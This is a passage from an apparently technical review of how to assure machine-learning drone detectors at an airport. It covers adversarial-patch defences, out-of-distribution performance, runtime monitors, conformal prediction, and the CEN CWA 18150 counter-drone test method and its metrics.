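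Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is far below what real applications need. They also attacked their own detector and lowered its recall by only 1.1%, which suggests it is more robust than they can prove. But they estimated each step of the attack from five noisy samples, so a more thorough attack might lower recall further.

A near-unanimous result doesn't help much either. For a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies, *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the size of change that the certificate covers:

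r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B))

A is the winning class's share of the vote, and B is the runner-up's. With σ = 0.25, shares of 99% and 1% give a radius of 0.58, which is only a sixth of the size of the change made by repainting the drone. More noise would increase the radius, but it would also make the drone harder to detect.

Each certificate also applies to only one image and one trained network, so retraining the network invalidates all existing certificates. Under the airport's 6-of-12 rule, an encounter has a guarantee only if at least six of its 12 images are certified. Certifying an image requires knowing its true bounding boxes, so operators can't check during an encounter whether it has a guarantee.

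### Defences tested only against known attacks

Most defences come without a proof. Many look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences, nine of them uncertified. With no defence, YOLOv3's average precision for detecting people was 28% under attack. One defence, which smooths areas of unusually sharp texture, raised this to 85.1% on average across the attacks, and another, which uses a generative model to find areas that look unlike normal images, raised it to 85.4%. But against the most effective attack for each defence, the figures were 61.7% and 81.2%. An attacker will choose the most effective attack, so the second defence protects the detector much better than the first, despite their similar averages.

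The patches in that comparison targeted the detector but not the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which target both, can substantially bypass existing defences, because such defences rely on assumptions about what patches look like. Sharp texture was typical of the patches researchers had seen, but a patch can work without it, and an attacker who knows about the smoothing step can look for a pattern that passes through it. Defences held up better if they used complex or random models, or relied on properties that all patches share.

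Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Lébé and colleagues trained two detectors on the same two attacks, one a standard network and the other a network with a limit on how strongly most of its layers can respond to a change in the image. The standard network did slightly better on the two attacks from training but worse on the other four, by up to 15 percentage points. A developer who tested only the familiar attacks would have chosen the weaker detector. Adversarial training also lowered the standard network's mAP on ordinary images by about 15 points.

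Uncertified defences protect many more objects against today's attacks than certified defences can guarantee to protect, and most need much less computation. A project can reasonably install one, but the evidence for it is only as good as the best attack tried against it. Lébé and colleagues describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. Even *CertMask* (2025), a certified defence against patches, leaves unknown patch sizes to future work.

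### Ordinary concealment

An intruder can evade detection without attacking the model. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish adversarial inputs from "semantic shift", in which an object belongs to a known class but has unfamiliar attributes. Their example is a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. A home-built drone with an unusual airframe is the same kind of problem, whether its owner chose the shape to avoid detection or used the parts that were available.

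No certificate guarantees that a detector will find a drone with a new airframe or one that approaches at low altitude. The proofs above start from an image of a particular object and cover precisely defined changes to its pixels. Nobody can specify every airframe that people might build, or every way a low-flying drone might look against its background. A drone behind a building isn't in the image, so no property of the network can make it detect the drone.

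If a dependability case describes a detector as "certified against adversarial attack", an airport manager could easily get the impression that the detector is hard to evade. A detector with perfect certified recall against stickers could still miss 30% of drones in front of trees.

### What a case can offer instead

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *ARMOR* (2026), the attacker puts a printed patch on the roof of their own car to hide it from a fixed aerial camera that watches traffic. Woo and Lee also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, which gives a worst case for patches of that kind.

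For the imaginary airport, the threat model might cover an intruder who can buy or build any drone under a metre across, attach printed material to it, watch the site for a month and choose the route and time. It might exclude intruders who can get into the camera network or obtain the trained model. Each of these assumptions about the intruder needs its own evidence. If the detector is a lightly retrained public YOLO model, for instance, it would be unwise to assume that intruders can't obtain something very similar.

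People who did not build the detector should then try to defeat it. They should know how the defences work, as in *ARMOR*, which tests against attacks designed with the defence in mind. Digital tests can find candidate attacks with little effort, but the testers have to try several of them in real scenes. Woo and Lee would have underestimated the risk if they had printed only the candidate that did best in digital tests. For concealment, the equivalent is a series of flights by skilled pilots who choose how to approach.

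Repeated test flights along one low route can put an upper bound on the miss rate for that route. But if testers try sixty different evasion tactics and all of them fail, they cannot put such a bound on the miss rate for the next tactic, because they did not draw the sixty at random from the tactics that intruders will use. They can only report what they knew, how long they had, what they tried and what worked. If a skilled team with full knowledge of the detector fails to evade it for three months, that is decent evidence that it would detect a drone flown by a casual intruder, but weaker evidence that it would detect one sent by a state.

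Adding a sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, helps because there is no reason to expect a pattern designed to fool a camera to work on it. The threat model should still include an intruder who knows about both sensors.

Intruders change their tactics, which can make the claim outdated, so the case also needs a rule for when to reopen it. The airport could commit to repeating the tests whenever someone publishes an attack that works on its type of detector, an incident elsewhere involves a new airframe or route, or its own system misses a drone for unexplained reasons. The rule should specify who decides and what the airport does in the meantime, such as posting human observers.

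### Does natural variation matter more?

Some engineers would rather spend the money on problems such as fog, gulls and distant targets than on adversarial attacks, and they have a good argument. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues were not aware of any adversarial attack on a real system "in the wild". Printed patches become less effective with distance. Detectors such as those Lenhard and colleagues tested already miss many small drones that nobody is trying to hide, so an intruder facing such a detector has little reason to use a printed patch.

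Successful evasion leaves little trace. If a patch hides a drone, the system records nothing, and an investigator who later learns of the flight will probably blame the distance or the light. The incentive to evade detectors also grows as they improve and more sites install them. Unlike fog, a determined opponent looks for a system's weakest spot. Ferreira and colleagues say that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose runtime monitors, so preparing a system for bad weather does not necessarily prepare it for an attack.

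For a civil airport, the first argument seems stronger for now, at least for patches. It is much weaker for concealment, because flying low takes no expertise in machine learning. Test flights with unusual airframes and low approaches are therefore the best use of a limited budget, since they cover both natural variation and deliberate evasion. A military base whose opponent has its own engineers should also pay for tests with patches.

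## What can be shown about conditions the test data did not cover?

Test flights show how a detector performs with the drones, weather and cameras the tests included. An airport will also run the detector in other conditions, and what the airport can claim about its performance there depends on why the tests left those conditions out.

Some conditions are in the ODD but rare in the test data. For example, only 15 of the imaginary airport's 1,200 trial flights might have taken place in fog. As with the fixed-wing drones, the claim for fog would then rest on those 15 flights alone, and strengthening it would require more flights in fog.

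Other conditions are outside the ODD. The ODD that Belcaid and colleagues wrote for their drone detector ends at 10 pm, so no claim covers a drone at midnight. The operator needs a way to tell when the system is outside its ODD. A clock is enough to check the time of day, but haze is harder to check.

The most difficult conditions satisfy every line of the written ODD but differ from the test data in a way nobody thought to list. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* includes an example from a thermal camera that seems to adjust its contrast automatically. In one recording, the contrast of the whole image changes abruptly and the detector stops detecting a drone that is still visible. An ODD that lists drone types, weather and hours would cover the images both before and after the change.

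### How much do detectors lose?

For the same paper, researchers trained one YOLO model separately on each of five sets of thermal images and tested each version on all five test sets. Two of the sets come from a FLIR camera and an InfraTec camera that filmed the same flights at the same sites. Comparing these two sets nearly isolates the effect of the camera, although the cameras' viewpoints and fields of view also differed. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.25.

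| Training images | Tested on FLIR | Tested on InfraTec |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |
| CST Anti-UAV | 0.751 | 0.543 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.764 | 0.619 |

The detector trained on InfraTec images does almost as well on FLIR images as the detector trained on FLIR images. But the FLIR-trained detector does much worse on InfraTec images than the InfraTec-trained one, so a detector that works on a second camera doesn't show that one trained on the second camera would work on the first.

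Training a detector on images from the camera it will be used with evidently doesn't guarantee the best results. On FLIR images, the two detectors trained on entirely different collections beat the one trained on images from the FLIR camera, at least under this lenient matching rule.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector trained on CST Anti-UAV missed 54% of the drones in its own test set, 60% in images from the FLIR camera, 93% in images from the InfraTec camera and 99.9% in LRDDv3. The LRDDv3 images show heat in false colours instead of greys, which may explain much of the 99.9% miss rate, but they also differ in viewpoint and scenery.

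An mAP of 0.543 is surprisingly high for a detector that misses 93% of drones. It suggests that the detector put boxes on many of the InfraTec drones but gave those boxes scores below 0.25. If so, a lower threshold would recover some of these drones, but the operators would need labelled images from the new camera to check this.

The best-controlled measurement of the effect of weather uses simulated images. Lenhard and colleagues rendered 15 simulated flights again in rain, snow and fog, keeping the drone, camera and buildings where they were in the clear versions. They tested YOLO models that had not been trained on such weather. Snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, but the share of detections that were false hardly changed. Operators notice false alarms but usually not misses, so a detector that is failing in snow can appear to be working normally. Losses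 in real weather may differ because the simulation leaves out effects such as drops on the lens.

Lenhard and colleagues also recorded real footage at two sites, with the camera in the same position in summer and winter. Before they added synthetic weather to the training data, their detector missed 31% of drones in summer and 21% in winter at one site, and 7.6% and 2.5% at the other. It probably did better in winter because both sites have trees in the background, and a drone is harder to see against leaves. The share of false detections fell from 8.3% to 0.6% at the first site but rose from 1.0% to 5.4% at the second. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of winter at one site and apply it as a correction at another.

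### How runtime monitors work

When tests don't cover every condition, a runtime monitor can help detect unfamiliar ones. It checks the detector during use and rejects inputs or outputs that it classifies as unreliable. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the scene.

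An input monitor runs before the detector. It can compare readings from other instruments with the ODD and, for example, declare the detector unavailable when a visibility sensor at the airport reads less than a kilometre. It can also measure simple properties of the image, such as brightness, and reject images whose values were rare in the training data.

Internal monitors use activations, the numbers that each layer of a network produces as it processes an image. Developers record the activations for training images that the network processed correctly and set boundaries around those values. In use, the monitor rejects a detection if its activations fall outside the boundaries. The landing-system paper proposes a variant in which developers identify the internal features the network relies on. The monitor discards any estimate made without those features, even if the image looks normal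 and the network's confidence score is high.

Output monitors check whether the detector's results make sense. For example, a half-metre drone that the radar places at 800 metres can't fill a quarter of the image, and no drone can cross the whole sky between two images. Another method is to run several separately trained networks on the same image and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

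### Three monitors on a landing camera

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a small YOLO model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the model on simulated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 simulated images of 79 others. They counted a box as correct only if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.7.

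The monitors work one after another:

1. The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position, pitch, roll and yaw against the ODD, the cone of approach positions that Cappi and colleagues defined. It can't check the weather, because the dataset has no weather information.
2. The image-statistics monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four values is at the extreme end of its range in the training images.
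3. The activation monitor examines the last layer of the network for each box that the detector returns. Developers sort the activations from correct training detections into groups and record the range of values in each group. The monitor rejects a detection that fits none of them.

Dario and colleagues count the detector as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or returns any false box. They then use three measures, each a share of all test images:

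- Safety Gain is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual Hazard is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- Availability Cost is the share on which the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The table shows their results per 1,000 images. The last column follows from the others.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Accepted images that are wrong |
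|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Activations | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

(The published recall of 0.781 implies that the detector misses the runway in 219 of 1,000 images, more than the 202 on which it is supposed to be wrong. The two figures may come from different confidence thresholds.)

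Together, the monitors reject 97 of the 202 images that the system gets wrong, but they also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have removed about 82 of the wrong ones. A system that trusts only the accepted images is still wrong on 17.7% of them, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

Safety Gain has to be read together with Availability Cost, because a monitor that rejected every image would have the highest possible Safety Gain and no Residual Hazard. Of the three monitors, only the one for activations clearly beats chance, since the detector was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

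The operating-conditions monitor is worth having even though it finds few errors, because it keeps the system within the conditions for which there is evidence. The detector was right on 159 of the 205 images that the monitor rejected, but those images were outside the ODD, so no claim covers the detector's answers on them.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. These are some of the results for the image-statistics monitor, again per 1,000 images:

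| Damage | Detector wrong | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 41 | 150 |
| Mild noise | 319 | 319 | 679 |
| Heavy fog | 293 | 281 | 666 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 386 | 60 | 134 |

With mild noise, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the detector was right on two thirds of them. With the blur, it rejected 194 images, about as many as when the images were undamaged, although the detector made nearly twice as many errors. The blur probably has little effect on the four properties the monitor measures. An airport that relied on this monitor would lose the use of its detector in slight noise but keep trusting it when a dirty lens blurred the images.

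### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

These results support an earlier objection by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Much research on monitors tries to recognise inputs that differ from the training data, but a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a network's errors a perfect monitor of this kind would catch. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones in 27 ways, used two networks, and assumed that the monitor rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every ordinary one. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also got some ordinary images wrong. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or altered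 by an attacker.

Rejecting everything unusual also discards correct answers. In one example, doubling the brightness of the images lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. These experiments used networks that classify whole images, so the exact figures don't apply to drone detectors. The argument is still a good reason to score drone-detection monitors by the errors they catch, as Dario and colleagues do.

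A missed object is harder for a monitor to catch, because there may be nothing for it to examine. The activation monitor on the landing camera checks only the boxes that the detector returns. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 816 of 1,000 images. The monitor rejected only 47 of those 816, probably because the detector found no runway in most of them and so returned no boxes to check.

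A landing system can treat an empty result as a sign of failure, because there is always a runway ahead. An airport's drone detector can't do this, because it returns an empty result nearly all the time, and that result is nearly always correct. Its monitors can detect a missed drone only indirectly, for example when the radar tracks an object that the camera hasn't confirmed, or when a track ends abruptly in open sky.

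Input monitors don't depend on the detector's bounding boxes, so they can still warn that the camera is in fog. The system then has to tell the operator that the detector is not covering that part of the sky. If it silently discards the images instead, it will miss any drones the detector might have found in them.

### Margins with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a margin of error to a model's output and guarantees how often the truth falls within it. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied it to detectors that look for signals beside French railway lines. The basic version works as follows:

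1. Run the trained detector on labelled calibration images that were not in its training data.
2. For each signal it finds, note how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole true box.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable share of failures.
4. In use, enlarge every predicted box by that many pixels on each side.

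The guarantee is then:

P(the enlarged box contains the whole true box) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any detector, however poor, and for any number of calibration images large enough for step 3 to work. Suppose there are 99 calibration signals and α is 0.1. The margin is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If a new signal comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90 places, in which case the margin is large enough to cover it.

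The words "equally likely" depend on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration data and the new data together would not change the probabilities. A new camera or a change in the weather can break this assumption. Suppose the errors were spread evenly between 0 and 10 pixels during calibration, giving a margin of about 9 pixels. If a new camera spreads them evenly between 0 and 20 pixels, the same margin is large enough for only 45% of signals, and nothing in the output shows that the guarantee has failed.

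Conformal prediction can't extend a claim to conditions missing from the calibration data. Even for conditions the data includes, the guarantee is an average, so coverage at night can be much lower.

Andéol and colleagues took 3,414 images from videos of 41 railway lines and set α to 0.1. The guarantee held for every detector they tested: at least 92% of the true boxes were inside the enlarged ones. Boxes from an untuned YOLO model had to be enlarged by an average of 35% in width and height, less than those from either of the other two untuned detectors.

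That model was also the worst detector of the three, with an average precision of 0.23. Its margins were small because the few boxes it returned were accurate. The guarantee covers only signals the detector finds, so a detector's margins can shrink if it misses difficult signals.

To account for missed signals, Andéol and colleagues also tried a version that limits the average share of signals left uncovered in an image. Two of their five detectors could not meet the 10% limit however much their boxes were enlarged, because they returned no boxes in too many images that contained signals. A YOLO model tuned on railway images could meet it only with boxes about 13 times as wide and high as the originals. For a drone 20 pixels wide, the box would be 260 pixels wide and would show little more than the drone's general direction. This version also does not limit false detections.

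### Does a target still apply in the rain?

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) test whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another. Their detector finds cars in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They study potential triggering conditions, a road-vehicle safety standard's term for circumstances, such as rain, that can set off hazardous behaviour.

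The detector combines four separately trained networks. A detection gets a high uncertainty value if the networks' estimates of the car's position differ or their confidence that the car exists is low. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a chosen threshold. The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each LiDAR frame and then averaged over frames.

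Patel and Jung choose the threshold on data from one condition, such as clear weather, and use it unchanged in another, such as rain. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. The target holds there if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes values on both sides of the limit, the result is inconclusive.

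With an exploratory limit of 10% wrong detections, one threshold met the limit in clear weather (9%) but exceeded it in rain (17%). The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones, did not reveal this problem, and even rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856. The uncertainty values were as informative in rain as in clear weather, but more of the detections were wrong before the threshold was applied.

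With a limit of 1%, some thresholds passed in the new condition, but they rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A threshold can easily meet this target by accepting almost nothing. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects, because each correct detection that the system rejects leaves the driving software without information about a car.

Patel and Jung calculated these results as if each frame were independent, which they acknowledge is wrong for frames from the same drive. When they counted whole sequences instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive, all of them at the exploratory 10% limit. For a limit of 1%, a tester needs at least 299 sequences to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it in each condition, with no wrong detections. One of their two datasets has 150 sequences for this purpose, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

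For rare conditions, the data usually won't settle the question. Knowing this is still useful because it keeps a developer from assuming that a figure measured in clear weather also holds in rain. Patel and Jung recommend treating such a condition as unverified and recording more data. If the target clearly doesn't apply, they suggest a new threshold for that condition, a narrower ODD or an additional safeguard elsewhere in the system.

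### Narrower use, a fallback or monitoring in service

Narrowing the permitted use is the easiest option when a basic instrument can check the restriction, and its effect is simple to calculate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component approved only for use in Germany. If half of all use outside the approved scope happens outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those cases, the check catches 49.5% of all use outside the scope. According to the paper, there is no reasonable way to get such a figure for a learned monitor, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

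Restricting the ODD also removes protection. An airport that excludes fog from the ODD has no drone detector in fog, and an intruder can wait for a foggy day. The airport also cannot exclude a condition that nobody has thought of.

A fallback that doesn't rely on machine learning can take over when the detector is unavailable. In Pai's taxiing example, the pilots' own continuous lookout is the fallback. Fallbacks that use simple sensors are cruder. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser can't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so a car that relied on it would have to brake hard for everything. Similarly, an airport that fell back on radar alone would have to respond to many birds.

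Ferreira and colleagues recommend backup sensors for hardware faults but say these sensors can't handle objects with unfamiliar attributes. That seems right for a second camera with a similar network, but it is probably too strong for radar, which can measure the position and speed of an airframe that appeared in no training images. Any fallback needs its own evidence for the conditions in which it will take over. For example, human observers are a poor fallback for a camera that fails in fog, because fog limits their sight too.

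Of these options, only monitoring in service can reveal a difference nobody listed. But a missed drone usually leaves no record. The airport could watch for changes in the detector's scores or uncertainty values, which needs no labels, but Patel and Jung leave to future work whether this would reveal the kinds of change they found. Until that is known, the airport needs to keep flying test drones after the system enters service.

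It also needs a rule, written in advance, for when to stop relying on the detector. Suppose the airport makes ten test-drone flights a week, spread over the conditions in the ODD, and withdraws the detector if it misses two or more drones in any block of 50 flights. The calculation treats the flights as independent.

| True miss rate | Chance of withdrawal after one block |
|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (the limit) | 0.7% |
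| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 97% |

This rule would almost certainly catch a serious failure within five weeks, and about once in 14 years it would wrongly withdraw a detector that just meets its limit. But it would usually take about a year to catch a detector that misses four times as many drones as its limit allows. Monitoring on this scale can't replace the 1,200 flights before installation, though it can catch the kind of collapse in performance that occurred when researchers moved a thermal detector to another camera.

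Like retraining, a new camera or an update to the camera's image processing should suspend the claim, even if the detector has not yet missed a drone. After any of these changes, the airport should rely on its fallback until a new set of test flights is complete.

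## How are complete drone-detection systems tested in the field?

Test flights can support a performance claim only if everyone agrees on what to fly, where to fly it and what counts as a detection. Manufacturers have mostly made these choices themselves. Geert De Cubber, who heads the robotics unit at the Belgian Royal Military Academy, said that several companies claimed to detect 90% or 95% of drones, but that without a standardised test "these performance claims are worthless" (Savage, 2023).

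That seems right for a percentage given alone, since 95% could refer to images, seconds or whole flights, at 200 metres or 2 kilometres. It would be too harsh on a company that hands over its flight logs, because a buyer could use them to work out what the figure means.

De Cubber was speaking at a trial held by COURAGEOUS, a European project to develop such a test. INTERPOL's *Project Courageous* gives the project's total budget as 2.3 million euros and lists police partners from six countries alongside research institutes. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the resulting method, CWA 18150, as *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024). It covers detection, tracking and identification, but not stopping the drone. Testers treat the system as a black box and score what it reports, whatever sensors it uses.

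The method is set out in a workshop agreement among interested parties, in this case police forces, research institutes and companies such as Rheinmetall Air Defence. Such an agreement is not an official standard, although CEN-CENELEC's *New CWA for monitoring the misuse of drones* (2024) presents the method as standardised. According to CEN-CENELEC, the public could comment on the draft until 28 August 2024. The workshop approved the final text a week later.

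### Ten scenarios and the blanks in them

The project analysed 823 drone incidents worldwide and wrote ten scenarios, set at a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a maritime border. Each scenario specifies the drone and its load, height and speed, as well as the light, weather and surroundings. Users can add their own scenarios.

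In the airport scenario, a fixed-wing drone 50 to 70 centimetres across takes off on a rainy evening from a private yard more than 3 km from the centre of the runway. It carries a camera and flies at a height of 100 to 120 metres, following programmed waypoints meant to take it across the path of landing aircraft.

The fixed-wing drone flies at 10 to 30 km/h, which is slow for that type of aircraft. At 30 km/h it takes two minutes to cover a kilometre, while the drone at the imaginary airport takes 50 seconds at 72 km/h (20 metres per second). The land-border scenario also has a range of 10 to 30 km/h, but CEN's worked example of a flight for that scenario uses 72 km/h. Two testers could therefore both follow the document and give a system very different amounts of time to react.

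The method also lists requirements for each scenario and ranks them as "shall", "should" or "may". Some rankings are odd. The system "shall" be able to send alerts through a messaging service such as WhatsApp, but only "should" detect drones that fly autonomously, even though the drone in the airport scenario does so. Regular checks of the system's false-positive and false-negative rates are only a "may".

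Users have to fill in most of the numbers themselves, and many entries read "t.b.d." This is reasonable because a prison and an airport need different limits. But the airport list gives users little to start from. Seven of its twelve performance requirements concern computing power, memory or storage, and none limits false alarms. The main detection requirement is to detect all drones within the detection area, and no finite number of flights can show that a system does this.

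The government-building list includes limits on both kinds of error, but the limit on false negatives is worded backwards. It requires a false-negative rate of "no less than" a value the user chooses, which literally means the system must miss at least that share of drones. The document clearly means a maximum, since it says elsewhere that the user should specify one. A buyer who copies the list into a tender needs to correct the wording first.

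CEN's guidance on warning time is better. CEN advises users to calculate the time from the site's security plan, using the drone's top speed and the nearest place where someone could launch it unseen. For example, a drone launched 600 metres away and flying at 20 metres per second arrives in 30 seconds. If the guards need 20 seconds to respond, the system has 10 seconds to raise the alarm. The sign detector's figure of 12 images came from the same kind of reasoning.

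### Flying the tests

A "red team" plays the intruder. Each flight follows a numbered script that fixes the drone model, height, speed and waypoints, and testers repeat the same path at different speeds. The script also divides the area around the sensors into zones. The system must raise an alarm for any drone in the monitored zone. It may track drones farther out, but raising an alarm for them lowers its score. The tests also include periods without an intruder, to expose false alarms, and one suggestion is to hire a falconer to provide birds.

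Each test drone carries a GPS logger, and testers compare the system's tracks with the logger's record, which they treat as the ground truth. The planned route isn't accurate enough for this, because wind and the autopilot push the drone off the straight lines between waypoints. The logger's and the system's clocks also need to agree, because a one-second difference makes a drone flying at 20 metres per second appear 20 metres from where it was.

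Birds, passing vehicles and other people's drones carry no loggers, so testers can establish that a track matches none of their own drones but not what caused it. If someone else's drone flew into the area, detecting it would count as a false alarm.

The project tried the method at Athens Airport, at the Lombardsijde military base in Belgium and at the ATLAS test centre in Spain. According to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, the teams flew commercial and home-built drones. Besides the scripted flights, police units flew "blind" missions with no set path, to imitate the erratic movements of a real intruder. These flights are probably the most informative, because a company can't prepare for a particular route, but they are harder to repeat for a second system.

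Comparing systems fairly is difficult even with scripted flights. Cameras and other passive sensors can record the same flight at the same time, but radars can interfere with one another, so they have to be tested one at a time, and the weather may change between the first test and the last. The method includes recording wind, rain, visibility and radio noise throughout, but it does not yet include a way to correct the scores for them.

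### Counting seconds

The main metrics follow each drone through time:

- Time to first detection (the paper calls it "detection immediateness") ends here at the first detection, even if the system has not yet confirmed an alert.
- Track completeness is the share of the drone's time in the area during which the system has at least one track on it.
- Track spuriousness describes how many of the system's tracks belong to no real drone.
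- Probability of detection is the share of real drones, or of their time in the area, that the system correctly reports as drones.

The gap between track completeness and probability of detection is useful for judging a learned detector. Suppose a drone spends 100 seconds in the area and a radar tracks it throughout, but the camera's detector confirms it as a drone for only 60 seconds. Track completeness is then 1.0 and probability of detection is 0.6, because for 40 seconds the system tracked the object without recognising it as a drone.

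Counting by duration also gives different results from counting by image. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second of a drone that is in view for a minute, and the detector finds the drone in every second image. Recall per image is 0.5, but track completeness is close to 1 because the tracker easily bridges gaps of a tenth of a second. If the detector instead finds the drone in every image for the first 30 seconds and then loses it, recall per image is still 0.5, but track completeness falls to about 0.5.

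Counting by duration has a serious weakness of its own, which is that slow drones count for more than fast ones. Here are three invented flights:

| Flight | Seconds in the area | Seconds reported as a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering near the car park | 500 | 490 |
| Crossing at moderate speed | 80 | 70 |
| Fast and low | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 560 |

The probability of detection is 560 out of 600, or 93%, when measured by duration, but two out of three when measured by flight. The missed drone leaves the least time to respond but makes up only a thirtieth of the total time. CEN's written definition of the metric refers to a number of alarms, which suggests counting flights, whereas *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* defines the quantities used to calculate it as durations. A buyer should ask for both figures.

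The average detection time also excludes the missed drone unless testers count it as late, and the method does not define a position accuracy for it.

### One name for two false-alarm rates

Both documents describe the false-alarm rate in words as the share of all alarms that are false. If TP is the time during which the system correctly reports a drone and FP is the time during which it reports one that isn't there, this means:

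false-alarm rate (in words) = FP / (TP + FP)

CEN gives no formula. The 2025 paper does, but its formula describes a different quantity:

false-alarm rate (by formula) = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TN stands for true negatives, cases where no drone is present and the system reports none. The first quantity is one minus precision, and the second is the false-positive rate. The paper gives no method for measuring true negatives as a duration, but the natural choice is the drone-free time during which the system reports no drone.

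Suppose the three flights above are part of a one-hour trial, and the system shows a false track for 140 of the 3,000 seconds without a drone. The table compares that trial with two longer periods in which false tracks are just as frequent.

| Period | Drones correctly reported | False tracks | Rate in words | Rate by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, three flights | 560 s | 140 s | 20% | 4.7% |
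| Ten hours, same three flights | 560 s | 1,652 s | 75% | 4.7% |
| A day with no drones | 0 s | 4,032 s | 100% | 4.7% |

The system behaves the same way in every row. The rate as defined in words, like precision, depends on how often drones appear, so a trial with many drones makes the system look better. The rate given by the formula does not, but 4.7% sounds harmless even though it amounts to 67 minutes of false tracks a day. A company could advertise 4.7%, and a buyer could take it to mean that fewer than one alarm in twenty was false.

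Neither version shows how often the system disturbs its operator, because the 140 seconds could be one long track or 70 tracks of two seconds each. Radar engineers often use "false-alarm rate" differently, to mean the number of false alarms per unit of time, as the imaginary airport's limit does. A contract should therefore state the formula and the unit as well as the metric's name.

Track spuriousness has a similar problem. The paper's verbal definition is the average number of tracks that represent no real drone, but its formula divides that number by all the tracks present. If the system mistakes ten gulls for drones while no drone is in the area, the result is 10 by the verbal definition and 1 by the formula. The formula also gives 1 for a single gull.

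### From metrics to a score

The method converts each metric to a score between 0 and 1, weights the scores by the user's priorities and combines them. A combined score can hide a serious failure. For example, with equal weights, a system that scores 0.6 for probability of detection and 1.0 for both position accuracy and promptness averages 0.87. A system that scores 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7 on the same metrics averages only 0.78, although it misses far fewer drones.

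CEN already asks users to set an acceptable range for the important parameters, and regards a system outside that range as useless. If users applied those limits first and used the combined score only to rank the systems that pass, good position accuracy would not compensate for missed drones.

Before the field trials, the researchers checked their scoring in simulation. Manufacturers don't disclose how their products work, so the researchers had no models of real systems and built a simple generic one. That was enough to test whether the scoring gave sensible results, but it couldn't provide evidence about any product.

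### Why the results are secret

The test method and the file format in which systems record their tracks are public, but the results are not. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* names no winners and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, explaining that performance data on systems protecting critical infrastructure is security-sensitive.

This is reasonable because intruders could use a published table of a system's weak spots to plan their approach to any site that uses the system.

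Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the paper's conclusion that the trials confirmed the method's ability to tell systems apart. The researchers also compared their measurements with data from the companies that took part. If that data included the companies' performance claims, the comparison could have shown how accurate those claims were, which would be the best available test of De Cubber's remark.

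INTERPOL describes a plan to share test results with all relevant authorities, so a police force may have access to figures that a private airport or an independent assessor can't see. An assessor without access shouldn't treat participation in a COURAGEOUS trial as evidence of good performance, because participation doesn't show how well a system did. The assessor can ask to read the results under a confidentiality agreement, or the buyer can pay for a new trial that uses the public method.

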